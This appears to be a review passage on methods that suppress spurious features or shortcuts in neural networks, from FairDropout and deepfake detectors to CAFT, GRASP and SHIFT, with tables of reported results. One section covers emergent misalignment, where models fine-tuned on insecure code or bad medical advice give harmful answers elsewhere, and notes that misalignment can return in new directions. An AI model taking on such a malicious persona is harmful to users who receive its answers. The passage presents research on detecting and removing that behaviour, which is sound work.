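A network that relies on a shortcut can still get the exceptions in its training data right by memorizing them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) give this as one reason such networks score well in training but fail on new images from the same small groups. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, looked for the memorizing units in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. For 100 blond men and 100 people from other groups, they removed units one at a time until the network's prediction changed. Predictions for blond men changed after fewer removals, which suggests that a few units had memorized them. Removing the units found for a blond man raised worst-group accuracy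 on the test images in about three quarters of cases.

FairDropout divides a layer in advance into shared units, which are active for every image, and memorizing units. Each training image uses only a fixed, random subset of the memorizing units. For example, if 20% of a layer's 1,000 units are shared and each image uses 20% of the rest, there are 200 shared units and each image uses about 160 of the 800 memorizing units. At test time, FairDropout turns off all the memorizing units.

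The method needs no labels for the spurious feature. Nanfack and Belilovsky chose its settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only class labels. The figures below are worst-group accuracies with settings chosen this way. MetaShift shows cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays. Last-layer retraining used validation images balanced by class, since the groups were unknown:

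| Dataset | ERM | FairDropout | Last-layer retraining | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 70.6% | 67.1% | 70.3% |

FairDropout beats ERM on all five datasets, by 2 to 20 points, but the gain depends on the method's settings. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 71.7 to 56.1 percent, well below ERM, when half of the units were shared instead of a fifth.

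It is less clear why the method weakens a shortcut. The shared units are trained on every image, so they can learn to detect grass as easily as cows. If the memorizing units fit the few images of cows on beaches, those images may do less to make the shared units learn the cow's shape. Nanfack and Belilovsky leave open whether the shared units memorize less. If the shortcut holds for every training image, there are no exceptions to memorize.

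### Finding units from a few examples

In *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples*, Le, Schlötterer and colleagues (2026) analyse a trained model to find a few images for which it relied on the spurious feature. They use these images to identify the most relevant units in an intermediate layer, then regularize the units' influence so that the model learns to depend on other features. The method doesn't require a balanced validation set or labels for the training images, and some combinations of class and spurious feature can be missing from the data.

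The benchmark site Wizwand lists Le and colleagues' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 89.2 percent when 95 percent of the training backgrounds match the bird, and 90.7 percent when all of them do. The second figure would be impressive, because ordinary training (ERM) usually does much worse when it has no mismatched examples to learn from. The listing includes no ERM result from the same set-up, so it doesn't show how large the gain is.

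Several of the same researchers tested a related method against a baseline in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026). The method leaves the trained classifier unchanged. The researchers argue that a single unit often carries both spurious and core features, so muting it would remove both. To get more specialized units, they train a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer's activations. They then correlate each new unit with the presence of the spurious feature in a small labelled set, mute the 1 percent with the highest correlations, and convert the result back into ordinary activations for the classifier.

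One of their datasets, ISIC, contains photographs of skin tumours. Half of the benign examples include a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5 percent of the malignant ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups:

| Dataset and network | Original classifier | Muting, 25 | Last-layer retraining, 25 | Muting, 200 | Last-layer retraining, 200 |
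|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

Muting has its largest advantage over retraining the last layer when labels are scarce. Deciding which units respond to a bandage takes fewer examples than learning new weights for the whole layer. With 200 images per group, the two methods were almost equal in ResNet-50, and retraining was better in AlexNet. Muting also worked with labels from a single class. Using 25 images of benign tumours with bandages and 25 without, it reached 74.3 percent worst-group accuracy on ISIC in ResNet-50.

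### Deepfakes: labels for the forgery method

A detector trained on one kind of fake face often fails on another. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to traces specific to each forgery method. Their approach requires every fake training image to be labeled with the method that produced it. They train a linear classifier to predict the method from the detector's features, then extract the directions in which the methods differ most.

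These directions are the suspected shortcut. When the researchers kept only this part of the features, the detector still worked well on the kind of forgery it had trained on, but it did far worse on other kinds.

To choose units, they calculate two scores from each unit's weight vector w:

decision score = |w · n| / (‖w‖ ‖n‖)

method score = σ |w · u|

Here n is the direction that separates real from fake, u is the direction in which forgery methods differ most, and σ is the strength of u. A unit can be muted if its decision score is above the median and its method score is among the highest. Units are muted when the finished detector is used, without changing its weights.

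Wang and colleagues also have a version that acts during training. It leaves the units active but removes part of the gradient along the suspected directions. The table shows how both versions did after training on face reenactment, in which one person's expressions control another's face. The score is 1.0 for a perfect ranking of fakes above real images and 0.5 for chance:

| Network | Unseen forgery | Baseline | Muting after training | Editing gradients in training |
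|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Edited faces | 0.377 | 0.907 | 0.674 |
| Xception | Fully synthetic faces | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.761 |
| ResNet-50 | Edited faces | 0.403 | 0.406 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-50 | Fully synthetic faces | 0.677 | 0.700 | 0.760 |

Muting greatly improves Xception's results on edited faces but makes almost no difference to ResNet-50's. When Xception is trained on the other two kinds of forgery, muting raises its average score by only about 0.001. Editing gradients is more consistent, but combining the two methods can be worse than muting alone, as it was for Xception on edited faces, where the combination scored 0.764.

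Muting worked best when between a quarter and a half of the units passed the cut-off for the method score. When only a sixteenth passed, too much of the shortcut remained, while muting every unit with an above-median decision score removed useful evidence of forgery. Wang and colleagues trained on reenactment and measured this on synthetic faces. Someone facing a new kind of forgery would have no images of it to help decide where to set the cut-off.

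Labels for the source of each image can serve the same purpose in other tasks. In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to weaken channels that reveal which domain an image came from, such as a particular hospital. Because this can also suppress core features that correlate with the domain, they add a second set of losses to protect those features.

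### Removing a concept from a language model

In language models, a concept often corresponds to a direction that combines many units. Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to remove such directions during fine-tuning. If h is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, removing v gives

h − (h · v)v.

During fine-tuning, CAFT removes a direction v from the activations h in chosen layers. For h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), the same as muting the first unit. For v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1.44, −1.08), so both units change but neither becomes zero. Fine-tuning can't lower the loss by relying on the direction in the layers where it is removed. One version of CAFT finds candidate directions with principal component analysis, and another with a sparse autoencoder. Both need labels that identify the unwanted concept.

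The main test concerns emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that the training examples all share a malicious persona as well as the task. In support of this, the same insecure code didn't have that effect when the examples presented it as educational.

Removing a direction can also remove information that the model needs. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo find in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that methods which penalize reliance on shortcuts sometimes suppress causal features too. *BiasFlow* (2026) gives an example from CelebA. After a hair-colour classifier was trained with a penalty on the gender direction, several other facial attributes were harder to read from the network's features.

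Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to avoid this loss by editing gradients instead of activations. Their method, GRASP, appeared in May 2026 and has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, a technique that learns a compact change to each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each change, described by an input direction v and an output direction u, and discard the fine-tuned weights.
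3. Fine-tune again from the original model, removing that pattern from the gradient G of each matrix at every step: G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). GRASP changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The corresponding weight keeps its pretrained value, so fine-tuning can't strengthen that connection, but the model can still use what it learned about the concept in pretraining.

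GRASP needs no labels because it assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many. Let A be the average strength of the persona's part of the gradient, M the strength of the task's part, and r the number of directions over which the task's part is spread. With enough examples, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pattern they find matches the persona with an alignment of at least about

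1 − 2M / (A√r),

where 1 is a perfect match. If M is a tenth of A and r is 25, the alignment is at least 0.96. If M is five times A, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing. The procedure still removes the strongest pattern in that case, and it may belong to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the subject inspect the pattern first.

They tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, leaving out incoherent answers, and the share of coding answers that were insecure. A high second figure is good here, because insecure code is the task that fine-tuning was supposed to teach:

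| Method | Labels for the concept | Misaligned | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient editing, labelled direction, 1 pass | Yes | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient editing, labelled direction, 2 passes | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | No | 0.0% | 86.2% |
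| GRASP, 3 passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP kept 98 percent of the task performance and produced no misaligned answers. Its advantage over the better version of CAFT is clearer on the task than on misalignment. The test has 800 answers, so 0.5 percent is only four answers, and a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent could still produce none.

In the two rows with a labelled direction, misalignment returns with more training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona in new directions, much as copied shortcuts can survive muting. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports the same effect when training penalizes a spurious direction. In one experiment, the direction carrying the feature rotated by up to 62 degrees. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero after a third pass, but longer training could bring it back.

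The other two tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent with GRASP. Both models scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the medical data. A variant of CAFT that used GRASP's directions scored 2.85 on style, but 1.3 percent of its answers were misaligned.

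In the last test, ordinary fine-tuning on mostly right-leaning financial posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose to only 0.397. The financial advice also scored higher for substance with GRASP, at 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. But both methods made the advice worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69.

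### Pruning influential units after training

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) permanently disable some of a language model's most influential units. They use ten examples to rank the units by their effect on the model's preferred answer, then try pruning different percentages of units in different layers and keep the combination with the best accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ from 70.5 to 78.1 percent, while random pruning left it unchanged. They use the correct answers to choose the layer and percentage, but not to rank the units. The experiments measure task accuracy and do not directly test whether the pruned units carried spurious features.

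### SHIFT and the dispute over its test

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, which relies on a person to identify spurious features in classifiers built on language models. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoder features because people can interpret them more easily than single units. It estimates the effect of muting each feature, and a person then inspects the most influential ones and mutes those unrelated to the task. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional.

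In its simplest form, the estimated effect of muting a feature with activation a on an output m is

−a × ∂m/∂a.

This is again the product of activation and gradient, with the sign reversed. Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between zero and the activation a to make the estimate more accurate. SHIFT's ranking therefore resembles those of methods that mute the top units automatically, but SHIFT also uses a person's judgment. The person can keep a feature about medicine and remove one about gender even if both have the same score.

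SHIFT was tested on a classifier trained on short biographies of nurses and professors, in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On biographies without that correlation, the original classifier was 63 percent accurate. SHIFT with retraining raised this to 93 percent, the same as a classifier trained on data without the correlation. The training data had none of the counterexamples that other methods need, so SHIFT relied instead on a person's judgement of which features were spurious.

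The test may have been too easy. After pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" are removed from the biographies, an ordinary linear classifier trained on an early layer of the same small language model reaches 93.7 percent accuracy without a sparse autoencoder. Much of SHIFT's own success also depends on individual words. Without retraining, muting all 55 selected features gives 88.5 percent accuracy and 76 percent worst-group accuracy. Muting only the ten that come directly from the model's representation of single words gives 85.6 and 72.3 percent. Muting only the other 45 gives 84 percent accuracy but 58.5 percent worst-group accuracy.

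One reply is that this is a weakness of the dataset and not necessarily of SHIFT. Deleting gendered words also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to reveal signals that nobody anticipated. That advantage is hard to demonstrate with a shortcut as familiar as gender. Later work, including CAFT, has had promising results on harder but still fairly artificial tasks. A stronger test would use a concept that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one.

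### The price of better evidence

RSC needs only class labels and about a dozen lines of code. The other methods ask for more information, more work or both:

| Method | What someone has to supply | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | Class labels | A second pass through the classifier at each step |
| EvA | Unbiased images, which EvA-E can do without at some cost in accuracy | About 10 minutes to try 90 settings of EvA-E |
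| FairDropout | Class labels | Choosing the layer and two rates |
| Muting autoencoder units | As few as 50 images labelled for the spurious feature | Training a sparse autoencoder |
| Deepfake detection | The forgery method behind each fake | 16 seconds to train the extra classifier for muting |
| CAFT | Labels for the unwanted concept | Finding its direction and removing it during fine-tuning |
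| GRASP | Nothing, though a person should check the pattern | A second fine-tuning run |
| SHIFT | A judgement about each influential feature | Training sparse autoencoders and inspecting features |

None of the comparisons above includes RSC, so we can judge the value of the extra information only indirectly. On CelebA, RSC was 1.3 points less accurate than ERM in OoD-Bench, while EvA-E raised accuracy on the exceptions by 36 points in its own tests. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the extra information is worth collecting when the shortcut is known, especially since fifty labelled images are few compared with the thousands needed to train a classifier.

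A shortcut that nobody has noticed can't be labeled. EvA-E and GRASP can still run without labels, but both then assume, as RSC does, that whatever dominates is spurious. Labels for one shortcut also don't protect against another, as the results on UrbanCars showed.

Researchers can also obtain evidence by editing suspected shortcuts in the training data, as Alavi did. They increasingly use generative models to make these edits and other models to check them. This reduces the work of collecting counterexamples, but someone still has to suspect the right feature.
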